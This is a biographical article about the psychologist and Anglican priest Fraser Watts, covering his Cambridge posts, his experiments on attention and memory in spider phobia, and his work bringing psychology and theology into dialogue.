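# Fraser Watts: psychologist, Anglican priest and scholar of science and religion

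## Training, posts and ordination

Fraser Watts is a British clinical psychologist who spent part of his career researching emotional disorders in Cambridge. The Church of England ordained him in 1990. He was President of the British Psychological Society in 1991–92, and in 1994 he took up a new lectureship in theology and natural science at Cambridge University. He later became Reader there, a senior British rank traditionally just below professor, and retired in 2013. He is now Executive Secretary of the International Society for Science and Religion (ISSR), a multi-faith learned society.

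### From Oxford to the Applied Psychology Unit

Watts told the psychologist Nicholas Gibson that he became interested in religion at about the age of 10 and had been involved in the church ever since. He became interested in psychology in the sixth form, the last two years of English secondary school, and went on to study it at Oxford. In the interview, published as *Reflections on psychology and religion* (Gibson, 2011) in *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society (BPS), he said it "took a while" to bring the two together. Nairn's *Fraser Watts*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, continues the account from Oxford.

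Watts's two interests finally met at the Applied Psychology Unit, the Medical Research Council's psychology laboratory in Cambridge, which is now the Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit. Its scientists studied how people attend, remember and carry out skilled tasks, often with a practical problem in mind. Watts worked there on what Counterbalance's *Fraser Watts* calls the cognitive aspects of emotional disorders, which means roughly how attention, memory and thought work in people who are anxious or depressed.

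In his spare time at the unit he wrote his first publication on religion, *The Psychology of Religious Knowing* (1988), with Mark Williams. He told Gibson that he was very taken with the cognitive approach to psychology and wanted to think through what religion involved from that point of view. He was applying the methods of his day job to something he had practised since childhood, so he approached religion as an insider rather than as a detached observer trying to explain other people's odd beliefs.

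### Ordination and the BPS presidency

Watts was ordained in 1990, according to Gresham College's *The Revd Dr Fraser Watts*. He became president of the British Psychological Society almost immediately afterwards, while a working priest. The society's *Founders, Fellows, Presidents and Members* lists him among its past presidents as "Revd Dr Fraser Norman Watts".

The BPS is both a learned society and a professional body. Ten people founded it at University College London in October 1901. Its president leads the society, represents it in public and by custom gives a presidential address. The term is fixed, and was one year in Watts's time. Two former heads of the Applied Psychology Unit held the office before him, Frederic Bartlett in 1950–51 and Donald Broadbent in 1964–65.

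*The Psychologist* printed Watts's address "Is Psychology Falling Apart?" in 1992. Two years later, in a lecture published as *Are Science and Religion in Conflict?* (1997), he summed up its main plea, that psychologists in one part of the discipline should recognise what those in other parts could contribute. He complained of repeated assertions that one part of psychology was all there was, and thought biologically minded psychologists especially prone to making them. He said that developmental, social and emotional approaches each had something to add, because human beings are too many-sided for any one approach to have all the answers.

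In the same lecture, Watts distinguished two kinds of reductionism. The pragmatic kind tries to explain higher-level phenomena by lower-level ones as far as possible. He saw nothing wrong with that, and he wasn't attacking biological psychology as such. The strong kind sets out in advance to explain away every higher-level human quality. His example was Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who had written that each of us is "nothing but a pack of neurones". Watts argued that no observation could establish such a claim, because "nothing but" is an assumption about what exists rather than a finding.

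If no single approach can fully explain human beings, there may be room for a religious one, but Watts needed further arguments to include theology. Social and biological psychologists disagree about a lot, yet they broadly agree on settling disagreements by collecting data and testing hypotheses. Theologians mostly don't work that way, so a plea for tolerance within psychology doesn't by itself justify including them.

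### The Starbridge Lectureship

In 1994 Watts became the first Starbridge Lecturer in theology and natural science at Cambridge. The novelist Susan Howatch had endowed the lectureship with £1 million, and it was named after Starbridge, the fictional cathedral city of her novels. The post was new because its holder was to work on the relationship between science and religion as a job, rather than as a sideline to physics or systematic theology.

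Larry Adler wrote to *The Independent* to ridicule the gift, blaming theology for evils from ayatollahs to the IRA. A reply in the same newspaper, *Exploring an issue of concern to millions*, pointed out that the natural sciences also had a mixed record, with military research the obvious example. Another correspondent, in *Scientific versus theological knowledge*, welcomed the money but was surprised that Howatch should present it as a discovery that science was not destroying religion, and wondered how many people still believed that it was. Interest in science and theology was already booming.

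In his public lecture of November 1994, which marked the endowment, Watts said that the Oxford biologist Richard Dawkins thought religion so obviously obsolete that he must have found the wish to fund such a post incomprehensible. Watts replied first with history. He said that no serious historian of science would now tell the story of a long war between science and religion that science won, which dates from two popular books of the late nineteenth century. Galileo's condemnation owed a good deal to chance events in Catholic politics, and Darwin had religious supporters as well as religious opponents. No Christian creed mentions whether the earth goes round the sun or whether humans evolved. Watts granted that creation matters to Christians, but said that theologians increasingly take it to mean a general dependence on God rather than a theory of how the planet and its species came about.

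This answers the nineteenth-century books well but Dawkins less well, because someone can accept that the history was messy and still think that theologians have nothing to teach. Watts addressed that charge at the end of the lecture, arguing that scientists also interpret their data in the light of theory, so the contrast between scientific fact and religious fantasy is overdrawn. He was careful not to take the likeness too far, and said that religious knowledge was more like understanding another person than like science.

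The more original part of the lecture was about which sciences mattered. Watts thought physics and cosmology had become much easier to square with theology than anyone could have imagined 150 years earlier. He thought biology and psychology had been slower to challenge religion but now did so more seriously. He therefore proposed to use the lectureship mainly to study human nature, the field he had trained in.

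He also rejected the common view that science and religion deal with separate parts of the world. He used falling asleep as an example. A researcher can record the brain's electrical rhythms as they grow slower, larger and more regular, or can study how thoughts fragment as attention drifts from the outside world and then from the body. Both accounts describe the same event, and neither makes the other redundant. He wanted psychologists and theologians to look at prayer and conversion through complementary accounts like these, and he harshly criticized much existing research on religion, calling part of it "a mindless empirical study of who believes in God".

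The analogy is imperfect. Both sleep researchers are scientists, and they can check whether the brain rhythms and the drifting thoughts occur together. It is much less clear what would count as checking a theological account of prayer against a psychological one. Watts said the idea needed more study to show how it would work in practice.

In November 2013 Cambridge's Faculty of Divinity (2013) announced the appointment of Andrew Davison, who has doctorates in biochemistry and theology, to the post Watts had held. The post has since become a professorship, and the Faculty of Divinity (2025) named Joanna Leidenhag as Davison's successor from October 2026.

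### Queens' College and St Edward's

While he held the university post, Watts was also a Fellow of Queens' College, Cambridge, and, as its Director of Studies in Theology, oversaw the work of its theology students. John Polkinghorne, a particle physicist who had resigned a Cambridge chair to become a priest, was head of Queens' when Watts arrived. In a tribute written after Polkinghorne's death in 2021, Watts remembered him as a very close colleague and a constant support. Watts remained a psychologist throughout his career, whereas Polkinghorne gave up physics before he turned to ministry and to writing about science and religion.

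He also continued as a priest, serving alongside his university work as vicar-chaplain of St Edward King and Martyr, a small medieval church in the middle of Cambridge. In the 1440s Henry VI demolished a church that two colleges had been using, to make room for King's College, and gave one of them, Trinity Hall, the living of St Edward's in compensation. Trinity Hall still appoints the vicar-chaplain, according to the church's *History*. St Edward's is best known for a sermon at Christmas 1525 in which Robert Barnes accused the Church of heresy, often treated as the start of the English Reformation.

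In October 2010, an anonymous volunteer for Ship of Fools, a website that reviews church services, attended a Sunday service at St Edward's where Watts presided. The review, *St Edward King and Martyr, Cambridge, England*, describes a dedication festival and baptism with about 40 people present, at which the poet and priest Malcolm Guite preached for six minutes. The reviewer hated the pews but found the plainsong that Watts chanted "strangely moving". By then St Edward's had become a centre for meditative Christianity, and it also held candlelit "Gothic" eucharists, communion services with a specially adapted liturgy, on alternate Tuesday evenings. One visit is limited evidence, but the taste for contemplation also appears elsewhere in Watts's life.

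Gibson suggested to Watts in an interview that some psychologists might think his life as a theologian and priest inconsistent with their discipline. Watts disagreed. He sees religion as at least as much about personal transformation as about claims to truth, and transformation is a psychological matter, so a priest often deals with psychological problems anyway. He said he talked about many of the same things in the pulpit and the lecture room, but assumed belief only in the pulpit. He also said that the setting of religious belief and practice gives such work an "efficacy" that a narrowly psychological approach often lacks. That claim could be tested, but he offered it as personal experience.

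### The Epiphany Philosophers

Watts is also a long-standing member of the Epiphany Philosophers, a Cambridge group that has discussed science, philosophy and religion, on and off, since its inaugural conference in April 1951. Its leading figure was Margaret Masterman, a philosopher and linguist who did pioneering work on computer translation. She and her husband, the philosopher of science Richard Braithwaite, shared a house with the philosopher Dorothy Emmet. That house was the centre of the community, according to Women in Parenthesis' *Mapping Connections*. From 1966 to 1981 the group published a journal, *Theoria to Theory*, whose title puns on the Greek *theoria*, meaning contemplation.

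Most of the record of Watts's own part in the group comes from Watts (2019), in *Mutual Enhancement between Science and Religion*. He describes the members as largely Church of England and dissatisfied with both science and the Church. They argued aloud, as philosophers do, and were merciless about loose thinking, whether their own or a visitor's. The group has recently revived, and its participants include Watts, the former Archbishop of Canterbury Rowan Williams, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks and the biologist Rupert Sheldrake.

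Watts takes from the Epiphany Philosophers an impatience with the question of whether science and religion are compatible. He thinks showing that two things don't contradict each other is a limited and rather negative achievement. The group wanted science and religion to change each other. That meant giving more attention to contemplation in religion, and getting rid of assumptions that scientists bring to the evidence and then mistake for results. Watts points out that Isaac Newton was undeniably a scientist and yet invoked God to explain the adjustment of planetary motions, so secular assumptions can't be a condition of doing science.

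His examples vary in strength. Quantum physics is a fair one, because several interpretations are theoretically coherent and physicists choose between them partly by taste. Parapsychology, the study of supposed powers such as telepathy, is a poor example because its disputes are over whether the effects occur at all, whereas physicists who disagree about quantum theory agree about what happens in the experiments. Watts finds "compelling" Sheldrake's evidence that dogs know when their owners are on the way home and that people can tell when someone is staring at them, and he attributes the widespread rejection of parapsychology more to doctrine than to evidence. But a sceptic can doubt these effects without holding an atheist metaphysics.

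Watts is more cautious about contemplation as a scientific method. Goethe studied plants by looking closely at how the leaves change in size and shape up the stem, then holding the whole sequence in his mind. Watts compares this to meditation. He isn't sure that it fully counts as science, and treats it as a disciplined way of forming hunches that still have to be tested.

### Retirement and a mistaken presidency

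Watts retired from Cambridge in 2013. He is Visiting Professor of Psychology of Religion at the University of Lincoln, a post he held by 2019. Lincoln Bishop University, a separate institution, also lists him as a visiting professor in its *Members of WRERU*. He began writing for a general audience as well. On his blog, which includes *Why Christmas music in shops is bad for you* (2017), he recommended looking at one's inner life through both psychology and spirituality. He called this a kind of "binocular vision", an image Polkinghorne had used for science and religion.

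Some notes about Watts contain errors about his presidency of the British Psychological Society (BPS). Everand, a digital library, describes him in an author note as "a President of the International Society for Science and Religion" (ISSR). The ISSR lists its past presidents as John Polkinghorne, John Hedley Brooke, George Ellis, Brian Heap, Michael Reiss and Niels Henrik Gregersen, and its current president is Edward Larson. It lists Watts as its Executive Secretary and describes him as a past president of the BPS, which probably led to the confusion. The Portobello Bookshop's note has the right presidency but misnames the society as the "British Psychological Association".

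## Experiments on phobia and other emotional disorders

Much of Watts's research in the 1980s was on people who are afraid of spiders. A specific phobia is a fear of one kind of object or situation, strong enough to disrupt someone's life even though they usually know it is out of proportion. Phobias are convenient to study because they have a clear trigger. An experimenter can bring a spider into the room or print the word "spider" on a card, whereas the worries of someone with generalised anxiety are harder to produce on demand. Watts and his colleagues used spider phobia to study how fear affects attention and memory, and whether those effects help keep the fear going.

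### The colour-naming test

In 1935 the psychologist J. R. Stroop asked people to name the ink colours of printed words. When the word "red" appears in green ink, people are slow to say "green" because they can't help reading the word. The emotional version of the test replaces the colour names with words that may matter to the person, such as "cobweb". The person names the ink colour as quickly as possible, and the experimenter compares the time with that for a neutral word, such as "sponge". Neither word has anything to do with colour, so if "cobweb" takes longer, its meaning has probably drawn attention away from the ink.

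Both example words come from Thorpe (1994), *Cognitive processes in specific phobias and their treatment*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that re-examined much of Watts's work. Watts published the original experiment, "Colour naming of phobia-related words", with McKenna, Sharrock and Trezise in the *British Journal of Psychology* in 1986. They compared people with and without spider phobia, using words printed on cards. They used spider words, neutral words and strongly emotional words unrelated to spiders, as well as the original test with clashing colour names.

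The people with spider phobia were significantly slower than the others to name the colours of spider words, but no slower on the general emotional words or the clashing colour names. That rules out the explanations that people with phobias are simply more distractible or that any upsetting word slows them down. Their attention went to the particular thing they feared, even when it was only a word they had been told to ignore.

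It is less clear that fear caused the slower colour naming. People with a spider phobia may just think about spiders a lot, and Thorpe cites evidence that words can slow colour naming without being threatening. In an experiment by Mathews and Klug, words such as "fearless" and "relaxed" slowed anxious patients because the words were relevant to their anxiety. Thorpe also points out that on a card one spider word follows another, so each may prepare the reader for the next. The list of emotional words was partly meant to control for this.

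Several other laboratories have since found the same slowing in people with animal phobias. In a 1996 *Psychological Bulletin* review of experiments on different disorders, Williams, Mathews and MacLeod concluded that patients are often slower to name the colour of words connected with their own condition. They also discussed possible mechanisms at length.

### Memory for spiders

Watts had already suggested in 1979 that a fear fades when the person attends to the feared object long enough to form a clear picture of it. Someone who notices a spider at once but then turns their attention away would never form that picture and so would stay afraid. Psychologists call this turning away cognitive avoidance.

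The idea reappears in *Cognitive Psychology and Emotional Disorders*, the 1988 textbook that Watts wrote with Mark Williams, Colin MacLeod and Andrew Mathews. As Thorpe summarises their theory, the mind judges whether something is threatening before the person is aware of it, and anxious people then orient towards the threat while other people orient away. Priming and elaboration follow. Priming is automatic and strengthens the mental representation of a word, so that a few of its features are enough to bring it to mind. Elaboration is more strategic and links the representation to others, which makes it easier to retrieve later. Watts and his co-authors suggested that people with a spider phobia might prime spider information strongly but fail to elaborate it, so they would notice spiders quickly but remember them badly.

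Williams, Watts and their co-authors expected emotion to bias thinking at some stages and not at others, a more specific prediction than those of the two leading theories of the time. In those theories, proposed by Aaron Beck and Gordon Bower, emotion should bias every kind of thinking, including memory. Williams, Watts and their co-authors warned that their own model rested largely on experiments with words.

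The evidence on memory was mixed. In 1986 Watts, Trezise and Sharrock showed people freeze-dried spiders mounted in lifelike positions, then showed them each spider again beside a similar one and asked which they had seen before. People with spider phobia did slightly but not significantly better overall. When the researchers divided the spiders by size, the phobic participants were better at recognising small ones and worse at recognising large ones. This fits the idea that only strong fear interferes with memory, but the researchers made the division after seeing the results.

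In 1991, Watts and Tim Dalgleish tested word recall in people with and without spider phobia. Those with the phobia recalled fewer spider-related words than control words, and fewer than people without the phobia did, but only when a live spider in the room had made them anxious. This could be because of cognitive avoidance or because they were watching the spider.

Watts's later attempts to narrow down the effect produced conflicting results. In an early report with Dalgleish, people with spider phobia remembered words for their own reaction, such as "scared", unusually well and words for the spider, such as "hairy", unusually badly. Watts and Coyle found no difference between the two kinds of word in 1992. In 1993, using lists that mixed them, they found the reverse of the early report. Their article, *Phobics Show Poor Recall of Anxiety Words*, proposed a mechanism "not unlike repression",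 in which forgetting anxiety words stops anxiety from building up. But according to Thorpe, the phobic participants in that experiment remembered both kinds of word better than the controls did. Their recall of anxiety words was poor only compared with their recall of words for the spider, which makes repression a strained explanation.

In *Recall and recognition memory for spider information*, Thorpe and Salkovskis replaced the words with video clips of moving spiders. People with spider phobia recognised the clips and recalled their details as well as anyone else. In the thesis version of the recall experiment, some of them looked at the screen only for a moment but remembered as much as the others, who watched for the full ten seconds. The evidence therefore fits the theory's claims about noticing threats better than its claims about forgetting them.

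### Spider-phobic children

Martin, Horder and Jones used colour naming to investigate where the bias comes from. People who fear spiders may learn it by repeatedly attending to them, until the fear and the attention become linked. In that case, the bias should grow with age. Alternatively, the bias may be part of the fear itself and should be there from the start.

The three researchers tested children with spider phobia and reported in *Integral Bias in Naming of Phobia-related Words* (1992) that spider words already slowed those aged 6 or 7. The size of the effect didn't differ significantly across ages up to 12 or 13, so they favoured the second account, which they called "integral bias".

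Failing to find a significant change is weak evidence that there is none, and a six-year-old may already have been afraid of spiders for years. Young children also read less fluently, so word tests are hard to compare across ages. Martin and Jones, in *Integral bias in the cognitive processing of emotionally linked pictures*, partly addressed these problems by using pictures and estimating how long each participant had had the phobia. The slowing stayed roughly constant regardless of age or how long the person had had the phobia. That strengthens their case, although other experiments with spider pictures have had mixed results.

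### Visible and masked words

A bias that comes with the fear may be automatic or strategic. An automatic bias, as the 1988 theory proposed, operates before a person knows what the word is. A strategic bias depends on awareness, although the name is slightly misleading because people taking the test do not decide to be slow.

Masking can test whether the bias is automatic. The computer shows a word very briefly and then covers it with a meaningless pattern, so the person sees coloured fragments but can't report the word. If spider words still slow colour naming, the bias must be automatic. If only visible words slow it, it seems the person has to recognise the threat first.

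Thorpe tested 34 people with spider phobia, 20 with other phobias and 21 with none. Each named the colours of 480 words, half of them masked after 16.6 milliseconds. These were the mean naming times in milliseconds:

| Group | Visible spider words | Visible emotional words | Visible neutral words | Masked spider words | Masked emotional words | Masked neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
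| Spider phobia | 694 | 664 | 676 | 598 | 593 | 597 |
| Other phobias | 636 | 651 | 647 | 577 | 591 | 576 |
| No phobia | 687 | 685 | 687 | 623 | 619 | 620 |

People with spider phobia took 18 milliseconds longer over visible spider words than over visible neutral ones. The difference for masked words was one millisecond. Thorpe took this as a sign that the bias is strategic. She suggested that people who recognise a threat turn their attention to it to prepare an escape, which makes more sense with a real spider than ignoring it. The experiment was published in 1997 with the conclusion that the slowing occurred only with visible words.

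The statistics support this conclusion less decisively. If masking matters, the group difference in slowing should be significantly larger for visible words than for masked ones, but Thorpe's direct test found no such difference (F < 1). The conclusion rests on a separate analysis of the visible words alone. Even in that analysis, the result depended on which comparison was used, and Thorpe wrote that the effect was "a very fragile one and may not even be present". The masked words may also have been shown too briefly, at 16.6 milliseconds, to register at all, in which case the experiment couldn't have detected an automatic bias.

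Later studies had mixed results. Van den Hout and colleagues, in *Preconscious Processing Bias in Specific Phobia*, tested 37 people with spider phobia and found that those with more severe phobias were slowed more by both masked and visible words. *Preattentive bias for snake words in snake phobia?* (2004) supports Thorpe, since visible snake words slowed 21 women with snake phobia more than 21 women without it, but masked snake words did not. The evidence for an automatic effect is better in general anxiety, where masked threat words have slowed patients in several experiments. For specific phobias, a strategic bias looks somewhat more likely, but the experiments haven't settled the question.

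### Whether treatment removes the bias

The 1986 paper also included a treatment study. Some of the people with spider phobia had desensitisation, facing their fear gradually over several weeks. Afterwards, spider words interfered less with their colour naming, compared with an untreated group retested after a similar interval. If that result held up, clinicians would have a measure of recovery that didn't depend on patients' own reports.

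Thorpe rejected the finding. She objected that Watts and his colleagues had used an unconventional statistical analysis that nullified it, and that the treated patients showed no significant improvement on a later test of avoidance. Several weeks of therapy might also leave people less preoccupied with spiders, regardless of any change in their fear.

In Thorpe's own study, 13 people with spider phobia received a treatment that took less than three hours. They learned to catch spiders with a glass and a piece of card, then let the spiders walk over their hands, moving on to larger spiders as their anxiety fell. Another 12 received no treatment and returned after three hours. Thorpe selected and assessed the participants using a 43-item questionnaire that Watts and Sharrock had published in 1984.

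The treatment worked well, but the colour-naming test did not detect the improvement. Treated people became 63 milliseconds faster at naming the colours of spider words, but also 59 milliseconds faster on neutral words. The untreated group became 48 milliseconds faster on both. Practice explains most of these gains in speed. Beliefs about spiders changed much more. Before treatment, the treated group rated their belief that meeting a spider would give them a heart attack at an average of 55 out of 100, and afterwards at 12. In the untreated group, the rating fell from 51 to 45. People whose beliefs about coping changed most also tended to improve most, whereas changes in colour naming were unrelated to improvement.

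However, spider words didn't significantly slow either group before treatment in this study, so there was no clear bias for the treatment to remove. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the test is a poor measure of recovery than that the bias survives treatment. Thorpe concluded that therapy changes what a spider means to the person. She used Interacting Cognitive Subsystems, Philip Barnard's model of the mind, to explain how someone can know that spiders are harmless and still feel in danger. The model has separate levels for stated and felt meaning.

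### How reliable is the test?

Watts and his co-authors had described colour naming as a "sensitive measure of individual differences in the emotional salience of words", and some psychologists still see it this way. In their 2024 review, *Relevance of the Verbal Interference Paradigm for Emotional Measurement in Psychology*, López-González and Hernández-Pozo recommend the emotional version as an objective diagnostic tool that avoids the biases of face-to-face assessment.

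A test timed by a computer is objective in that respect, but it may still fail to measure what it is meant to. In *Psychometric Properties of the Suicide Stroop Task in a Chinese College Population*, Niu, Feng and colleagues (2021) gave 121 students a version of the Stroop test with words about suicide. Its internal consistency was excellent, between 0.940 and 0.953 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the test revealed no bias in students who were having suicidal thoughts, and the scores weren't significantly related to how severe those thoughts were.

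The interference score is unreliable because it is a person's time for threatening words minus their time for neutral ones. Someone who is quick at one is usually quick at the other, so the subtraction removes most of the stable differences between people and leaves much of the random error. If both sets of times have reliability *r*, correlate with each other at *c* and are equally spread out, the reliability of the difference is (*r* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). With *r* at 0.95 and *c* at 0.93, it is only about 0.29. Consistent with this, when 33 people took an emotional version of the test twice, a week apart, their naming times were very consistent but their interference scores were not.

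This weakens the main finding of 1986 much less, because random error tends to cancel out when researchers average over a group. Spider words can slow people with spider phobia on average even if one person's score is a poor guide to their fear or to whether treatment has helped.

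## Psychology and theology at Cambridge

### Religious knowing

In 1988, the year of their textbook on emotional disorders, Watts and Mark Williams also published *The Psychology of Religious Knowing*. According to the publisher's description on the Chinese book site Douban, they argued that people gain religious insights in much the same way as they gain other knowledge, especially insights about themselves. They rejected the common view that nobody can know God directly and that believers therefore have to make do with faith.

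The comparison with personal insight comes from psychotherapy. A patient may agree with his therapist that he resents his father, and go on as before. Months later he may see it again in a way that upsets him and changes how he behaves. In a passage reprinted by the website Mockingbird (2011), Watts and Williams applied this contrast to religion, distinguishing merely intellectual religious insight from insight "chiseled out of experience". They thought people's feelings and conduct were more likely to match beliefs formed from experience.

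Watts also compared religious knowing with aesthetic appreciation and empathy. He told Gibson that religion has "a rationality of its own", which differs from the scientific kind. Hearing how a fugue works takes practice, and people can do it well or badly, so it isn't guesswork even though it involves no experiment.

This is a good answer to the charge that religion must be irrational because it isn't science, but it doesn't show that religious claims are true. If you think a friend is angry with you, you can ask her, and she may correct you. People who pray have no equally clear way to find out that they have misread God, and people who pray just as carefully in different faiths reach incompatible conclusions. The comparison with therapy has the same weakness, because a patient can have an insight about his father that changes his life but is mistaken.

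Watts (1997), in *Psychological and Religious Perspectives on Emotion*, argued that religion resembles emotion because both involve beliefs, feelings, behaviour and a social setting. He thought religion was closer to jealousy, which involves a lot of thinking, than to disgust, and closer still to a lasting mood. But he called the likeness "irrelevant" to whether religious beliefs have any validity. The same applies to the 1988 comparisons, so "knowing" is a stronger word than the psychology can justify, since nobody can know something that is false. Sceptics can't use the psychology to show that religious beliefs are false either, because a belief that comes from ordinary mental processes may still be true.

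The approach can produce testable ideas without settling that question. Watts suggested that Christians in prayer often go back over an episode of anger or sadness and reconsider what caused it. People who blame themselves for bad events are more prone to depression, and people who think others meant to thwart them are more prone to anger. Believers who feel close to God may attribute an event to God without quite treating the cause as either inside or outside themselves. Watts predicted that this would tend to protect them from extremes of pride and guilt.

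### Interacting Cognitive Subsystems

Interacting Cognitive Subsystems, the model that Thorpe applied to spider phobia, gave Watts a more precise way to describe the gap between intellectual and felt belief. Philip Barnard, who devised the model, proposed nine subsystems, each processing one kind of information and passing its results to others. Some deal with sights, sounds and bodily sensations, and others with speech and movement. Two are central to understanding. The propositional subsystem handles meanings that a person can put into a sentence and judge true or false, while the implicational subsystem handles the felt sense of what a whole situation amounts to. Watts (2013), in *Embodied Cognition and Religion*, stressed that the implicational subsystem, unlike the propositional one, has direct links to the state of the body.

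Take a woman in church who hears a priest declare that God has forgiven her:

1. Her mind turns the sounds into words, and the propositional subsystem extracts a statement, that God has forgiven her. She believes it and would say so on a questionnaire.
2. The implicational subsystem combines that statement with the priest's stern voice, the dark building and the tightness in her stomach. If the mixture resembles earlier occasions when someone was about to punish her, she feels condemned.
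3. The feeling makes her body tenser, and the tension goes back into the implicational subsystem as a further sign of danger.
4. The propositional subsystem turns the feeling into a thought, perhaps that she can't have repented properly, and the cycle starts again.

Repeating that God has forgiven her changes only one factor. A gentler voice, different music or years of kindness from other worshippers might change the others.

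Watts used the model mainly to understand religious experience. According to Counterbalance's *Cognitive Neuroscience and Religious Consciousness*, he argued that a theory of such experience should draw on theories of emotion that separate the intuitive perception of meaning from the ability to put it into words. That would explain how someone can be certain an experience meant a great deal but be unable to say what it meant. In 2013 he linked the two subsystems to the everyday contrast between "head" and "heart".

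Watts also matched Barnard's subsystems with slow verbal thinking and fast intuitive thinking, and with the left and right halves of the brain. He said these matches were rough, which limits how much they can support one another. Good evidence that the brain's hemispheres differ, for example, isn't evidence for Barnard's subsystems. Watts admired the model for its flexibility, since psychologists had already applied it to language, depression and computer use. But because the model can be applied so widely, it needs to make specific predictions before it can explain much about religion.

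Nicholas Gibson, who did his doctorate with Watts, tried to supply some evidence. In *The Experimental Investigation of Religious Cognition*, Gibson (2018) pointed out that psychologists of religion mostly used questionnaires, and argued that they needed new methods to reach the implicational level. On a questionnaire, the woman in the example would score as a confident believer in forgiveness. A Cambridge talk listed on talks.cam's *Dr. Nicholas Gibson* is titled "A religious Stroop effect?", so the group was looking for religious versions of the attentional bias that Watts had studied in phobia. Colour-naming scores would not measure an individual's faith any better than they measure an individual's fear. Zahl, Sharp and Gibson (2013) also addressed the measurement problem in *Empirical measures of the religious heart*, a chapter in *Head and Heart*, which Watts edited with Geoff Dumbreck.

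After leaving Cambridge, Gibson told Benjamin Carlson of the John Templeton Foundation, an American charity that funds research on science and religion, that psychologists were still far from being able to separate what people say they believe, what they think they believe and what they actually believe.

### The research group and the institute

Gibson's doctorate was also an early step in the growth of the Psychology and Religion Research Group, which Watts led at Cambridge University. According to the publisher's note to Watts's *Psychology, Religion, and Spirituality* (2017), the group is one of the largest in the field, and he led it for almost twenty years. He retired in 2013, so it must have begun in the mid-1990s, soon after he took up the Starbridge post. It may have had a different name at first. According to an author note at The Portobello Bookshop, two of his early colleagues,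 Rebecca Nye and Sara Savage, worked in a "Christianity and Psychology project" at the Cambridge Centre for Advanced Religious and Theological Studies. That project was probably the same group or its forerunner.

Money was the main obstacle, because British funding for graduate study in the subject was scarce. As Gibson told Carlson, the Templeton Foundation had been encouraging Watts to propose something, and Gibson wanted to test the ideas in *The Psychology of Religious Knowing*. A small grant funded Gibson's job for a couple of years. Several more grants followed, some quite large, and he stayed for 11 years, running the group's basic science. In 2011, while he had another proposal pending, the foundation offered him a choice between the grant and a job as a programme officer, and he took the job.

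One foundation provided much of the group's known funding, and its publishing arm, Templeton Press, published *Head and Heart*. Gibson said that the founder, John Templeton, wanted to expand people's thinking about God as well as to understand it. A funder with those interests is likely to influence which questions researchers ask, though this does not make the findings wrong. Gibson was a colleague of Watts when he interviewed him for *The Psychologist*.

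Watts dedicated his 2017 book to Savage and Léon Turner, and thanked Gibson, Alastair Lockhart, Ryan Williams, Liz Gulliford and Miguel Farias. The group also produced the Beta Course, a psychological introduction to Christianity under the headings "Being Christian, Becoming Whole and Building Community". Watts (2017) wrote on his blog that the course led to his book *Living Deeply* and a set of free accompanying films. He dropped the name "beta course" because it was uninformative and others were already using it. He considered "metanoia", a Greek word for a change of mind or heart, but decided it was too obscure.

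Watts also founded the Cambridge Institute for Applied Psychology and Religion, which is separate from the university research group he led until he retired. The institute continued some of the group's work afterwards. An author note in The Portobello Bookshop's *Victor Counted Author & Editor* names Watts as the institute's director.

He also contributed to public education as co-director of the Templeton-Cambridge fellowships, which brought journalists to Cambridge to study science and religion. *Project Co-director Fraser Watts Recommends*, a Templeton-Cambridge reading list, includes plenty of theology as well as books by critics of religion, among them Richard Dawkins's *The God Delusion* and Daniel Dennett's *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*. It incorrectly gives the title of Watts's own first book on religion as *The Psychology of Christian Knowing*.

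The American Psychological Association gave Watts its William Bier Award. Several of his former colleagues later wrote chapters for Routledge's *Mutual Enrichment between Psychology and Theology*, a collection edited by Russell Re Manning that follows Watts's approach. In his chapter on mindfulness, Mark Williams returned to the psychology of religious knowing.

### Dialogue and practical use

Watts told Gibson that psychology and religion meet in three main ways: scholars can bring theology and psychology into dialogue as two systems of thought, use psychology to study religion scientifically, or apply psychology in religious settings. He wrote or co-wrote a book on each, and said that the dialogue was his own main focus.

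In *Theology and Psychology* (2002), Watts brings the two disciplines into dialogue on subjects ranging from evolution, the brain and computer intelligence to the resurrection. Willem Smith, a researcher in practical theology at the University of Pretoria, assessed the book at length. In *Theology and psychology*, Smith (2005) writes that Watts looked at each discipline from the perspective of the other. Watts didn't want to merge them because he thought that would make one subordinate to the other.

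Watts used psychology to rethink the theology of the soul. Christians have often thought of the soul as separate from the body and able to leave it. Watts found this hard to reconcile with what scientists know about the brain, so he described the soul as a quality of the whole person. On life after death, he pointed to growing interest in bodily resurrection rather than the survival of a disembodied soul. In his discussion of hope, he used theology to inform psychology. Christians traditionally say that God's kingdom has begun but has not fully arrived. Watts thought that hope in general works this way, since people need both something still to hope for and some link between the future they can foresee and the ideal one. Psychologists could test that idea even with people who have no interest in the kingdom of God.

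The method works less well for God's influence on the mind. According to Counterbalance, Watts treated the brain and God as complementary explanations of religious experience, as he had proposed for prayer in 1994. He suggested that people "tune" themselves to God, and that conscience might be a kind of resonance with God's will. This image avoids the idea that God interferes now and then, but it gives no way to distinguish someone who is in tune with God from someone who only feels that way.

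Smith approved of the project. His main criticism was that Watts named pastoral care as one of four areas for dialogue, then deliberately left it out. Smith thought it essential because it could give direction to the other three. He also remarked that Watts could probably answer any criticism by saying that this was why he had invited further discussion.

Smith's complaint about pastoral care is partly unfair, because in the same year Watts, Nye and Savage published *Psychology for Christian Ministry*, which Smith mentions only in a list of Watts's works. Watts told Gibson that pastoral psychology had been the most important practical use of psychology so far, but that the book argued for many others, such as an occupational psychology of the clergy and an educational psychology of how people learn in church. He called the psychological training of clergy "woefully inadequate" and wanted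 churches to have their own professional psychologists. He also wanted clinical psychologists to be better equipped to deal with patients' faith, and thought the APA was well ahead on this. Still, Smith has a point, because with pastoral care in a separate book, readers of *Theology and Psychology* can't see whether its ideas about the soul or hope would help a priest with someone who is dying. His remark about open-endedness is more serious, because a dialogue needs some way to fail and Watts didn't provide a clear one.

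### Can psychology explain religion away?

In *Psychology, Religion, and Spirituality*, his survey of the scientific study of religion, Watts divided religion into experience, practice and belief, and refused to treat any one of them as the foundation of the others. He thought researchers had collected much detail without enough theory. He also conceded that they had mostly studied American and European Christians, mainly Protestants.

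Watts argued, much as he had against Crick, that psychology can't explain religion away, because nobody could prove that no other factor was relevant. Psychologists might find an explanation of religious life that was sufficient without God, but God might still be relevant. Critics can reply that a simpler explanation is better. Watts answered that simplicity is a good guide in physics but a poor one for human behaviour, which usually has several causes, such as biological and social ones.

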